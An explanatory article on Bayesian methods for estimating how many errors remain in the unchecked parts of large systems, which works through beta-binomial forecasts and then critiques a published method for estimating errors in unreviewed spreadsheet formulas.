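# Estimating error rates in untested parts of large systems from expert judgement and partial tests

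## The problem and the basic calculation

Large systems usually go into use only partly checked. A company's accounts, a financial model in a spreadsheet, the software in a telephone exchange and a new rocket all have too many components for reviewers to examine them all. Statisticians have several methods for estimating how many errors remain in the unexamined part. Bayesian methods treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in, so they can combine test results with expert judgement and the track record of the system's builders.

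Suppose a system has N components. Testers have checked n of them and found x wrong, and someone must decide whether to accept the other N − n as they are or pay for more tests. A component is wrong if it contains a fault, which is a defect such as a wrong formula or a coding mistake. The error rate is the share of components that are wrong. Testers sometimes count failures instead, which are occasions when a system or component does the wrong thing in use or under test. The arithmetic is the same for faults and failures.

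Suppose a system has N = 1,000 components, and testers check n = 100 of them and find x = 2 wrong. The obvious estimate of the error rate is the raw rate, x/n, which is 2% and suggests 18 errors among the remaining 900 components. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 100 tests. If the true rate were 1%, testers would find two or more errors in 100 tests about 26% of the time, and if it were 5%, they would find two or fewer about 12% of the time. The remaining 900 components could easily contain 9 errors, or 45.

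The raw rate is misleading when there are very few tests. Das, Guttromson and Catanach (2024), in *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis*, studied how parts of the US power grid would withstand the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. The tests destroy expensive equipment, so there may be only one or a few for each type of part. After a single test, the raw rate is either 0% or 100%, which implies that none or all of the similar parts will fail. Botts (2024) describes a related problem to reliability engineers in *Bayesian Statistics*. Many modern systems never fail during testing, which makes it hard to estimate their chance of failure with classical statistics.

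An expert who has watched the same team build five earlier systems knows things that 100 tests will not reveal, but experts tend to be overconfident. The review *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) reports that when researchers asked experts for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time, as few as 65% of the ranges did. Expert opinion alone also provides no rule for how much to revise an estimate when test results arrive.

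### From prior to posterior

Bayesian statistics supplies that rule. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the error rate before taking the current test results into account. The *likelihood* is the probability of getting those results at each possible error rate. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the *posterior*, the updated distribution for the error rate.

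For the prior, analysts usually choose a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, fix its shape. If p is the error rate, the height of the curve at p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

and its mean is α/(α + β). In the running example the prior will be Beta(2, 38). It has a mean of 5% and leaves about one chance in twenty that the error rate is above 12%.

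If the error rate is p, and finding one error does not change the chance of another, then the probability of exactly x errors in n tests is proportional to

p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

Multiplying the two expressions only requires adding the exponents:

p^(α + x − 1) × (1 − p)^(β + n − x − 1)

This is again the formula for a beta curve, now with parameters α + x and β + n − x. So updating only requires adding the number of errors to α and the number of sound components to β. In the example, Beta(2, 38) becomes Beta(2 + 2, 38 + 98), or Beta(4, 136), and the estimated error rate falls from 5% to 4/140, about 2.9%. If the testers check another 50 components next month, they use Beta(4, 136) as the new prior and add the new counts in the same way.

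The posterior mean always lies between the expert's figure and the testers' figure. A little algebra shows where:

posterior mean = [(α + β)/(α + β + n)] × prior mean + [n/(α + β + n)] × raw rate

With the example's numbers this is (40/140) × 5% + (100/140) × 2%, which is 2.9% again. The sum α + β plays the same role in the formula as the number of tests, so it can be called the prior weight, meaning the number of imaginary tests that the prior counts for. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Synthetic Priors*, trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1950 that every prior should be readable as the result of an imaginary past experiment. Beta(2, 38) amounts to 40 imaginary tests with 2 errors. A belief that a rate is about 10%, held with the confidence that ten real observations would justify, corresponds to Beta(1, 9).

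Stating a prior's weight as a number of imaginary tests lets engineers argue about whether their opinion should count for as much as 40 test results, instead of the vaguer question of how sure they are. But Botts found that reliability studies don't choose α and β consistently. Three studies he cites used Beta(3, 1), Beta(7.2, 0.8) and Beta(27.3, 0.5) for the probability that a system works, so the prior's weight ranged from 4 imaginary tests to nearly 28.

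As real tests accumulate, the prior matters less. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, illustrates this with the share of films that pass a certain test for the portrayal of women. Two viewers start with the same optimistic prior, Beta(14, 1), which has a mean of 93%. One then watches a sample of 13 films and the other a sample of 99, and about 46% of the films pass in each sample. The first viewer's estimate falls to 71% and the second's to 53%.

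### Predicting the untested part

The posterior describes an error rate. Whoever has to accept or reject the system wants to know about a count, namely how many errors there are in the 900 components that nobody has tested. The distribution of that count is the predictive distribution. To get it, take each possible error rate, work out the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 or more errors at that rate, and average them using the posterior as weights. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, prove the resulting formula for inspectors who check part of a batch of goods. Write M for the number of untested components, and a and b for the two parameters of the posterior. The probability of exactly k errors among the M is

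C(M, k) × B(a + k, b + M − k) / B(a, b)

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from M, and B is the beta function, which for whole numbers equals (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!. This is the beta-binomial distribution. With m for the posterior mean, a/(a + b), it has

mean = M × m

variance = M × m × (1 − m) × [1 + (M − 1)/(a + b + 1)]

In the example, M is 900, a is 4 and b is 136. The mean is 25.7 errors and the variance is 184, so the standard deviation is 13.6. Under the full distribution, the count has about a 90% chance of being between 8 and 51. There is a 9% chance of more than 45 errors, which is over 5% of the untested part. The chance of no errors in the untested part is about 1 in 3,200.

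If the error rate were known to be exactly 2.9%, the square bracket in the variance formula would equal 1, the variance would be 25 and the standard deviation only 5. Nearly all of the spread therefore comes from not knowing the rate, and the way to reduce it is to test a larger share of the components. An analyst who uses 2.9% in an ordinary binomial formula will get the right average but greatly understate the uncertainty. *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) makes this comparison for boxes of manufactured pins, some defective, and adds that the variance matters as much as the mean for questions about extreme outcomes.

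It can matter a lot whether one asks about the untested components or about the whole system. Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025) show this for tests that use up the items tested, in *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive*. They examined ISO 2859-2, an international standard that sets how many items inspectors sample from a batch. Under the standard, a batch that was bad before sampling has at most roughly a 10% chance of being accepted. In one of its plans, the inspector takes 50 items from a batch of 90 and accepts the batch if all 50 are sound. The buyer gets the other 40, and even one bad item among them puts the delivery over a quality limit of 2%. Starting from a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), 50 sound items give Beta(1, 51). By the beta-binomial formula, the chance of at least one bad item among the 40 is then 40/91, or 44%.

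### A weaker prior and a confident wrong one

The table repeats the example with three other priors. The test results are the same throughout: 2 errors in 100.

| Prior | Prior mean | Prior weight | Posterior | Posterior mean | Expected errors in the other 900 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 38) | 5% | 40 | Beta(4, 136) | 2.9% | 25.7 | 13.6 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 20 | Beta(3, 117) | 2.5% | 22.5 | 13.6 |
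| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2 | Beta(3, 99) | 2.9% | 26.5 | 15.8 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 1,000 | Beta(3, 1097) | 0.27% | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Halving the prior weight from 40 to 20 hardly changes the forecast. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), has a mean of 50% and is equivalent to adding two imaginary tests, one of which found an error. People often choose it because it seems to assume nothing, but when the real tests have found only two errors, the imaginary one raises the estimate noticeably above the raw rate. The result here happens to be almost the same as the estimate from the expert's prior.

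The last row shows the dangerous case, in which a lead developer is sure that about one component in a thousand is wrong and the analyst treats that confidence as worth 1,000 tests. The 100 real tests make up only 9% of the total weight. The forecast is two or three errors in the untested part, with a small standard deviation. If the error rate there is really 2%, the part holds around 18 errors, which has a probability of less than one in 10,000 under this forecast. More testing would help only slowly, since even if the raw rate stayed at 2%, it would take 900 tests to raise the estimate to 1%. *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability* (2025) reports that, in general, a larger α + β does more harm when a prior's mean is off by a fixed amount.

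As a precaution, an analyst can calculate how probable the actual test results were under the prior before updating it. Under Beta(1, 999), the chance of two or more errors in 100 tests is 0.8%. An analyst who gets a figure that low should go back to the developer before forecasting.

When tests find no defects, even a prior that isn't extreme can determine the answer. Göb and colleagues consider a batch of 1,200 items from which inspectors check 315 and find no defects. With a flat prior, their formula gives a 26% probability that the other 885 are also free of defects. With a prior whose mean defect rate is 0.3%, which they describe as not unrealistically optimistic for modern industry, the probability is about 75%.

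### Exchangeable and independent

The update relies on two assumptions that are easy to confuse. Components are *exchangeable* if shuffling their order or labels would not change the analyst's beliefs about them. Errors are *independent* if, at a given error rate, finding one does not change the chance of another.

The errors are independent only at a given error rate. Nobody knows the rate, so each error found is evidence that it is high and should raise the estimate for every other component. Under Beta(2, 38), the chance that the first component is wrong is 5%. If it is wrong, the chance for the second rises to 3/41, or 7.3%. The components are exchangeable, but their errors are not independent in the everyday sense. If they were, we could learn nothing about the other 900 components by testing 100.

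Bruno de Finetti's theorem connects the two ideas. Any endless exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones behaves as a mixture of independent sequences (Kirsch, 2018, *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*). So if you judge all components alike, and could imagine the series going on forever, your beliefs have the same form as an unknown error rate with a prior on it. The link is looser for real systems because they are finite. If a bug-tracking record proved that exactly 30 of 1,000 components were wrong, but not which ones, the components would still be exchangeable, yet finding one error would slightly lower the chance that the next component is wrong.

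Errors are often more common in some modules than in others, which affects the calculation. If the 100 tested components came from ten modules, ten from each, components in the same module may share an author and a deadline, so their errors bunch together. The usual measure of bunching is the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is the variance between modules divided by the total variance. Health researchers face the same problem when they sample patients from a few clinics, and *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives their standard correction, which is to divide the number of observations by the design effect, 1 + (c − 1) × ρ, where c is the number sampled from each cluster. With c = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 53, meaning that the 100 tests carry about as much information as 53 tests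 on components picked at random from the whole system. If all the components in each module were identical, testing more than one per module would add no information, and the effective sample size would be 10.

If module error rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 3%, even a correlation of 0.1 implies a standard deviation between modules of more than 5 percentage points. Most modules would be nearly clean and a few would be very bad. A rough correction to the example counts the tests as 53 with about one error, which raises the posterior mean to 3.3% and changes the forecast to 30 errors with a standard deviation of 17. That standard deviation is still a little too small, because errors cluster in the untested modules too.

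Errors can lack independence because they bunch together. They can also lack it because separate people make the same mistake on a hard task, a possibility researchers later tested with 27 versions of one program.

### Why the tested components must resemble the rest

Everything so far assumes that the tested and untested components are exchangeable. Random selection is the surest way to achieve this. If testers draw components at random, the results form an exchangeable sequence however varied the components are (*Formal construction of some exchangeable structures*, 2023). In practice testers rarely do so. They begin with the parts they think are risky, which makes the rest look worse than it is, or with the parts that are easy to reach, which makes the rest look better than it is.

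Work on AI systems that write software shows how large the problem can be, because the true success rates are known. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, took AI agents that had already attempted every task in four collections of programming problems and estimated their overall success rates from the results on only 10% of the tasks. With a random 10%, the raw rate missed the true score by 2 to 7 percentage points on average, depending on the collection. Another method, which picked tasks that about half of earlier agents had solved, ranked the agents well, but its raw rate missed by 16 to 25 points. A sample that works well for comparing two systems can therefore be useless for estimating how many errors either one has.

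An unrepresentative sample can still be useful if there is some way to relate it to the whole. On one of the collections, Chen and colleagues kept the same badly chosen tasks but used earlier agents' records to learn how results on those tasks related to full scores, which cut the average error from 23 points to 3.4. Without such records, the analyst must model how the sample was selected. Wilson, Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment*, describe a case where some items from a set of manufactured lots were sampled randomly and others came from a "convenience sample", which engineers had taken without randomising. The analysts added an unknown quantity for how much more likely an item with the feature of interest was to end up in the convenience sample, and estimated it along with everything else. The data were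 not enough to determine even the direction of the bias, but combining the two samples still made the estimate for the unsampled items more precise.

A second mismatch arises when tests miss errors in the components they cover. The basic calculation assumes a detection rate of 100%, meaning that a review finds every error in the items reviewed. If reviewers catch only half, the 2 errors found in the example correspond to about 4 actual errors, and the calculation needs an extra term for the detection rate.

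### Groups with few tests or none

When components plainly fall into groups, such as the work of different teams, a hierarchical model gives each group its own error rate and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, which is itself uncertain. Test results from one group shift the common distribution, and through it the estimate for every other group. Treating all components as exchangeable would ignore which group each belongs to, while treating each group as a separate problem would leave a group without tests with only its prior.

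Suppose teams A and B at the same company have each written 500 components. Testers have checked 100 of team A's and found 2 wrong, but have checked none of team B's. Before the tests, the company was equally likely to be careful or careless. Team error rates follow a Beta(1, 49) distribution, with a mean of 2%, if it is careful, and a Beta(4, 46) distribution, with a mean of 8%, if it is careless. Each team's expected error rate before the tests was therefore 5%.

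Under the beta-binomial formula, the chance of 2 errors in team A's 100 tests is 15% if the company is careful and 5% if it is careless. The probability that the company is careful therefore rises from 50% to about 75%. This lowers the expected error rate for team B, which has no tests of its own, to 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 8%, or about 3.5%. Team A's estimate falls further, to 2.5%, because it also takes into account the team's own results. The forecast for team A's 400 untested components is 10 errors, with a standard deviation of 7. For team B's 500 components, the forecast is 18 errors with a standard deviation of 19, so it remains very uncertain.

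A realistic model would let the company's average take any value and usually have more than two groups. *Rgbp* (2016), which documents a statistical software package, describes the standard version. Each group's estimate is a weighted average of its own raw rate and the common mean, which is weighted as if it came from r extra tests, where r measures how alike the groups are. A group with no tests gets the common mean. We can estimate r from the data if many groups have been tested, but not if only one has. In the two-team example, the number that links the teams (50 in both distributions) is purely an assumption. If the teams have little in common, team A's results should hardly change the estimate for team B.

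Engineers use such models to make predictions about equipment with no history. *Hierarchical spline for time series forecasting* (2020) fits one to the engine failure records of 99 naval ships with five types of engine. For a new ship with one of those engines, the forecast uses the model's estimates for that type. For an engine of a new type, the forecast can use only the top layer, which is common to all types. Das and colleagues arrange grid equipment by class, brand and model for the same purpose, and combine the few tests with experts' estimates of the voltage at which parts fail. They acknowledge that for expensive parts the result depends largely on the prior. In the example from Wilson and colleagues, the lots also had separate rates drawn from a common beta distribution.

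### Getting a prior from an expert, and checking it

Göb and colleagues prefer to base the prior on accumulated inspection data from the same process, and turn to experts when there is too little of it. Turning an expert's knowledge into a probability distribution is called elicitation. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, cite psychological research showing that simply asking people for a probability does not produce accurate ones. Some experts have a stake in the answer, as a developer does when estimating the faults in their own code. Others start from an earlier figure and adjust it too little, or give too much weight to a memorable disaster. Bedford and colleagues also distinguish the expert from the analyst who writes the questions and the decision-maker who will act on the answers, and see a benefit in keeping these roles separate.

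*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes one widely used procedure, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. A facilitator first trains the experts, then asks each for a minimum, maximum, median and quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability). The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers. The group discusses the differences, settles on one distribution, and hears what it implies in practice so that members can object. If they cannot agree, they describe what a rational, impartial observer of their discussion would believe.

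Two answers from an expert are enough to fix a beta distribution for an error rate. An expert who expects 5% of components to be wrong, and sees a one in twenty chance that the rate is above 12%, has in effect specified a Beta(2, 38) distribution. The facilitator can then read the forecast back to the expert, "So in 100 tests you expect about five errors, and you would not be very surprised to see none."

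An expert's probabilities deserve trust to the extent that they are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Events given a 10% probability should happen about one time in ten, and 90% ranges for the number of errors should contain the true count in about nine systems out of ten. Calibration can't be checked on a single system, because almost any outcome is compatible with a vague enough forecast. Analysts can partly make up for this by asking the experts questions to which the answers are already known. In *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), the experts answered 11 such questions, and every expert gave ranges that were too narrow to some degree. A distribution that combined their answers did better, and the true value was well inside it on every question.

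Experience alone does not cure overconfidence. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) cites research by the psychologist James Shanteau, who compared well-calibrated and badly calibrated professions and found that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they get consistent and detailed feedback on their error rates. Expert bridge players get this feedback with every hand, but a developer whose untested components are never examined gets very little. An analyst who has an expert's past estimates and the true values can measure the expert's bias and correct new estimates for it. To get the true values for an untested part, somebody has to go back later and count the errors.

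## Estimating errors in unreviewed spreadsheet formulas

A large financial spreadsheet can contain thousands of different formulas, and specialist reviewers in the City of London may spend from 25 to many hundreds of hours on one. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (Bradley and McDaid, 2009) proposes a cheaper approach, in which reviewers check only some of the formulas and the beta calculation combines their results with a prior to estimate the error rate in the rest. A manager can then use the estimate to decide whether to accept the spreadsheet, pay for more review or have someone rebuild it.

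The prior comes from whoever knows most about this spreadsheet or similar ones. This may be the reviewer, after a quick look through the file. Bradley and McDaid list what this person should consider: the developer's skill and experience, whether the company's deadlines put speed before quality, how complex the formulas are, and whether the file shows good habits such as documentation and version control. They give no rule for turning these impressions into numbers, so the reviewer has to choose α and β directly. Someone who knows very little can choose a vague prior.

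### The example with 900 formulas

In one example, a spreadsheet has 900 formula cells and an expert expects 20% of them to be wrong. The prior is Beta(2, 8), equivalent to having already checked 10 cells and found 2 wrong. The reviewer checks the first 20 cells and finds 2 wrong. Adding the 2 wrong and 18 correct cells to the prior gives Beta(4, 26), so the estimated error rate falls from 20% to 13.3%, compared with a raw rate of 10% in the checked cells.

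That leaves 880 unreviewed cells. The beta-binomial formulas give a forecast of 117 errors with a standard deviation of 55, and about a 90% chance that the number is between 40 and 220. Before the review, the forecast was 176 errors with a standard deviation of 107. Bradley and McDaid quote lower figures, about 110 errors before the review and 96 after it, because they give the most likely number instead of the mean. A manager budgeting for repairs needs the mean, which is well above the most likely number because both distributions have a long tail of high counts.

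Bradley and McDaid's example contains a slip. They describe the expert's belief as an error rate of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.0146, but 0.0146 is the variance of Beta(2, 8). The standard deviation is 0.12, or 12 percentage points. A standard deviation of 0.0146 would require a prior of about Beta(150, 600), which carries as much weight as 750 imaginary cells. The 20 real cells would then hardly affect the estimate, which would fall only to 19.7%.

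An expected error rate of 20% is also far above what auditors find in working spreadsheets. For their trial, Bradley and McDaid switched to a Beta(5, 95) prior, with a mean of 5%. With that prior, the same 2 errors in 20 cells give an estimated error rate of 5.8% and a forecast of 51 errors instead of 117. Twenty cells are too few to show which prior was better.

### Why copied formulas count once

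Spreadsheet users typically write a formula once and copy it along a row or down a column. If the original is wrong, the copies usually are too, so their errors are not independent. In the trial, Bradley and McDaid therefore counted a block of adjacent copies as one "unique formula". In their example, cells A5, B5 and D5 contain the same formula, each applied to its own column. A5 and B5 count as one unique formula because they are adjacent, and D5 counts as a second because an empty column separates it from them.

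Counting every cell would exaggerate the evidence, because one mistake can affect many cells. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, audited 50 spreadsheets from companies and other organisations and found 483 mistakes, which affected 4,855 cells, or about ten cells each. Suppose 20 unique formulas fill ten cells each, and two of the formulas are wrong. If the reviewer counts 200 cells with 20 errors, a Beta(5, 95) prior becomes Beta(25, 275), with a mean of 8.3%. If the reviewer counts 20 formulas with 2 errors, the prior becomes Beta(7, 113), with a mean of 5.8% and a wider spread.

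The rule doesn't remove all the dependence, since D5 in the illustration is still a copy of A5. Programs also differ in what they count as a copy. On the 50 spreadsheets that Powell and colleagues audited, one tool counted a median of 105 unique formulas per spreadsheet and another counted 193. The forecast multiplies an error rate by the number of unreviewed formulas, so the reviewer must use the same definition of a copy for both.

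### The trial on three finance spreadsheets

Bradley and McDaid tried the method on three spreadsheets that a higher-education institute used for the finances of its research projects. Two people reviewed the spreadsheets independently, following the audit procedure of Powell and colleagues, then compared results and agreed on the errors. They counted only formulas that produced an incorrect result. They worked through the worksheets in order, starting with the first formula on the first sheet, and updated the estimate after each unique formula.

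Bradley and McDaid used the same prior for all three spreadsheets, so their trial tested the updating but not the idea of fitting a prior to a particular developer, organisation or level of complexity. The prior was Beta(5, 95), which carries as much weight as 100 reviewed formulas, and they don't explain why they chose it.

To show how the updating works, they print the estimate after each of seven formulas. From the fourth formula onward, their figures don't follow their own rule, which adds every error found to the 5 in the numerator:

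| Formulas reviewed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean as printed | 5/101 | 5/102 | 5/103 | 5/104 | 5/105 | 6/106 | 6/107 |
| Correct mean | 5/101 | 5/102 | 5/103 | 6/104 | 6/105 | 7/106 | 8/107 |

After seven formulas the estimate should be 7.5%, not 5.6%.

To decide when to stop checking formulas, Bradley and McDaid set an acceptable error rate of 5% and tracked the posterior probability that the true rate was no higher. With a Beta(5, 95) prior, this probability is 56% before any checking. It reaches 95% after the reviewer checks 82 formulas and finds no errors. If one formula is wrong, the reviewer must check 109 in total, and if two are wrong, 135.

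In the first spreadsheet, errors came in bursts. The probability of meeting the limit dropped to nearly zero between the 50th and the 100th formula, recovered later, and finished at 20%. Bradley and McDaid concluded that this spreadsheet needed more testing or redevelopment. In the third spreadsheet, the probability passed 95% at about the 100th formula and stayed there, so they judged that the review could have stopped after 100 to 130 formulas. They published graphs for the second spreadsheet but no written conclusion.

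This stopping rule concerns the underlying error rate, but a manager would ask about the particular set of unreviewed formulas being accepted. Suppose the reviewer has found 82 sound formulas and 40 remain. There is a 95% probability that the underlying rate is at most 5%, but the beta-binomial formula gives only an 89% probability that at most 2 of the remaining 40 formulas (5%) are wrong.

A limit on the error rate also gives every error equal weight, whatever its effect on the results. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) reports 117 errors in 25 spreadsheets, confirmed with the help of the people who built them. Correcting 47 of these errors changed no result, while correcting one changed a figure by more than $100 million.

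### Base rates for the prior

A prior mean of 5% fits what researchers long believed about spreadsheets. Raymond Panko averaged the results of audits covering 43 spreadsheets and found errors in 5.2% of cells. *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) reports a much lower rate, 1.79% of the 270,722 formulas in 50 audited spreadsheets. Only 0.87% of all formulas gave wrong results. The other errors were poor practice, most often a number typed directly into a formula.

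Much of the gap comes from a report by Lawrence and Lee, which supplied 30 of Panko's 43 spreadsheets. These were project-finance models with a rate of 6.9%. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) point out in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* that this was the share of unique formulas about which auditors had raised an "issue" in a first draft. Developers revised the models six times on average before finishing them. Without these models, Panko's average falls to 1.3%, but it is then based on only 13 spreadsheets. Many issues also turn out not to be errors. In the study of 25 spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues raised 381 issues with the developers and ended up with 117 errors. If the same proportion held for the project-finance models, their error rate would be about 2%.

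Powell and colleagues expect the error rates from their audit of 50 spreadsheets to be too low, because they had no access to the developers and accepted suspicious formulas unless they were confident that something was wrong. Laboratory studies give higher rates. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports errors in an average of 3.9% of cells across 14 experiments in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. But laboratory spreadsheets are small and new, whereas people have used and corrected working ones for some time. All these field estimates come from audits that date from before 2010.

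The audit by Powell and colleagues measured the share of formula cells with errors, including copies, but Bradley and McDaid's model needs the share of unique formulas with errors. The two can differ a lot if people copy sound formulas more or less often than faulty ones. In the audit, the median spreadsheet with errors had 7 separate mistakes, and the median number of unique formulas was 105 or 193, depending on the tool. Dividing these medians gives a crude estimate that 4% to 7% of unique formulas have errors, or 2% to 4% if only wrong results count. A mean of 5% is therefore less extreme than it seems from the figures for cells, though still somewhat high if only wrong results count.

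The prior's spread is harder to defend, because error rates vary much more between spreadsheets than Beta(5, 95) allows. In the same audit, 68% of spreadsheets had wrong results in fewer than 2% of their formula cells, but Beta(5, 95) gives only a 5% chance of an error rate that low. 90% of the spreadsheets had wrong results in fewer than 5% of their formula cells, while the worst had a rate of 17%. Pryor describes similar variation among the project-finance models in *Project financing spreadsheets*, where more than 10% of unique formulas had reported errors in nine of the 30 models, and 20% did in one.

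Beta(0.5, 27) roughly matches the audit's 68% and 90%. It has a mean of 1.8% and carries the weight of fewer than 28 imaginary formulas. With this prior, 11 sound formulas in a row would satisfy the 95% stopping rule, compared with 82 under Beta(5, 95). Eleven formulas are very little evidence about a large spreadsheet, but they are enough here because the prior already gives a 90% chance of meeting the limit. That 90% comes from auditors who certainly missed some errors. A reviewer who reports a 95% probability should therefore also report the probability before the review.

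### What the developer and the organisation reveal

Bradley and McDaid base their case for using knowledge of the organisation on the study in which Powell and colleagues asked five organisations for five spreadsheets each. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no confirmed errors, and five of those nine came from one small consulting company with highly educated staff and, in the researchers' words, "a culture that demands excellence". Bradley and McDaid infer that another spreadsheet from this company would probably have a lower error rate than average.

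One of the five organisations does seem to differ from the rest, since all five of its spreadsheets were error-free. If the nine error-free spreadsheets had been distributed at random among the 25, the chance of any organisation having five of them would be only 1.2%. The other four organisations had 0, 1, 1 and 2 error-free spreadsheets, which is about as much variation as chance alone would produce, so the evidence that organisations differ comes almost entirely from one firm. That firm's employees also volunteered and chose which spreadsheets to submit, and the two largest organisations supplied some much bigger and more complex files, which have more places for an error.

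Spreadsheets from the same organisation can differ just as much. One of the other four organisations submitted two spreadsheets without errors and three with 4, 22 and 44 errors. In their literature review, Powell and colleagues describe an audit of three large workbooks at a single industrial firm, where the cell error rates were 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%. An analyst can use an organisation's record to shift the prior's mean, but these cases don't justify a narrow prior. A hierarchical model would account for this variation by giving each spreadsheet its own error rate within the organisation's distribution.

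A developer's experience is a weaker guide to error rates than most people would expect. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes a study in which Panko and Sprague compared undergraduates, business students with little or no experience of building spreadsheets, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. The groups' error rates did not differ significantly. Panko's later review cites research on other human error in which inexperienced people made about twice as many errors as experienced ones. It also reproduces estimates by Swain and Guttman that moderately high stress multiplies an experienced worker's error rate by five on tasks that require diagnosis and decisions. If these figures carry over to spreadsheets, a reviewer choosing a prior would learn more by asking about the deadline than about the developer's years in the job. Powell and colleagues asked developers what kept them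 from building better spreadsheets, and the most common answer was time pressure.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bradley and McDaid acknowledge that their model assumes reviewers find every error in the formulas they check. However, Panko gives an average detection rate of 60% over nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. The rate depends heavily on the kind of error. In one experiment with experienced spreadsheet developers, three of the 14 errors were each found by fewer than 10% of participants, and half were each found by fewer than 40%. No participant found all 14.

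Other experiments suggest the same. In the ones Powell and colleagues review, participants typically found between half and two-thirds of the errors that researchers had planted, though people working alone in one experiment found only a third. Few participants were trained to look for errors, so professional reviewers may do better. Software also missed many errors. In the audit of 50 spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues found that one tool's automatic tests failed to flag 64% of the cells with errors, and 90% of its warnings were false alarms.

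The correction for missed errors is simple if the detection rate is known. With an error rate of p and a detection rate of d, a reviewer will find an error in a share p × d of the formulas. A reviewer who finds 4 errors in 100 formulas at a detection rate of 60% should therefore estimate

p = 0.04 / 0.60 = 6.7%

instead of 4%. If 800 formulas remain unreviewed, the forecast rises from 32 errors to 53. The 100 reviewed formulas also contain about 2.7 errors that the reviewer overlooked, so the reviewed part is not clean even after someone has fixed the 4.

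The same correction works with a prior. At low error rates, 100 formulas reviewed at 60% detection carry about as much information as 60 formulas reviewed perfectly. Finding 4 errors then updates a Beta(5, 95) prior to approximately Beta(9, 151), which has a mean of 5.6%, compared with 4.5% without the correction. The stopping rule now requires about 137 apparently sound formulas to reach 95%, up from 82.

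Using two reviewers, as Bradley and McDaid did, helps less than one might expect because both tend to miss the same difficult errors. If each finds 60% of the errors and their misses are independent, together they find 84%. Suppose instead that each finds 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of both and independent misses within each group. Each still finds 60% overall, but together they find only 75%. Comparing the reviewers' separate lists would give a rough estimate of the detection rate, although it would be too high because they tend to miss the same errors. Bradley and McDaid report only the agreed results, so readers can't make this comparison.

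Reviewers can also count errors that aren't there, which biases the estimate upward. In the study of 25 spreadsheets, the developers' answers showed that fewer than a third of the issues were errors, which suggests that the bias could be large when nobody consults the developer.

Bradley and McDaid also admit that their forecast doesn't count omissions, which are missing components such as the number of workers in a labour cost formula. Some omissions make an existing formula wrong, but a reviewer will notice only by comparing the spreadsheet with the real situation it describes. In other cases a whole row is missing, so there is no formula to sample. Omissions made up 31% of all errors in one experiment that Panko describes and 53% in another, where he attributes the higher share to confusing wording in the task. If 31% is typical and reviewers notice none of the omissions, the true number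 of errors is about 45% higher than the forecast. Checking more formulas won't close this gap, because someone has to compare the spreadsheet with a list of what it should contain.

### Clustered errors and the order of review

The third weakness Bradley and McDaid admit is that their method assumes errors are independent. Counting copies once removes the most obvious violation of this assumption, but they note that formulas that use the same function, or that are close together, may also tend to be wrong together. In an example from the literature review by Powell and colleagues, inspectors found 45 errors in a large budgeting spreadsheet with 19 modules, all in just five of the modules. If the modules had been the same size and the errors spread at random, only one or two modules would have had none.

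This kind of clustering makes it risky to review a spreadsheet in sheet order. Suppose the reviewer of that spreadsheet had checked only the first five modules, about a quarter of the total. If the five faulty modules were equally likely to be anywhere, the reviewer would have had a 17% chance of finding none of the 45 errors. With a random sample of the same number of formulas from the whole spreadsheet, the chance of missing every error would be about one in a million. The model would treat both reviews as equally strong evidence, because it uses only the number of formulas checked and the number found wrong.

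Reviewing formulas in sheet order can also mislead systematically, because the beginning of a spreadsheet often differs from the rest. Pryor describes a university spreadsheet of marks for a small joint degree, which the chair of one of the departments involved had checked before an examiners' meeting in 2003. The chair looked only at the first row, where the formulas were correct, but a copying mistake had made the formulas in later rows wrong. At the meeting, the examiners noticed that the students' average marks did not fit the individual marks, and recalculated the averages by hand. A reviewer who counts copied formulas only once could miss the same kind of error by assuming that a row of similar-looking formulas contains perfect copies. Software that maps the copied formulas can show where the pattern breaks.

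Bradley and McDaid suggest choosing formulas at random and say they were working on this. Random selection takes extra work because a reviewer has to understand the surrounding sheet before judging a single formula in it. A reasonable compromise is to take a few random formulas from every worksheet. Random selection removes the bias from starting at the beginning, but it doesn't make errors independent. If the reviewer samples whole blocks or worksheets to save time, the clustering of errors still reduces the effective number of tests.

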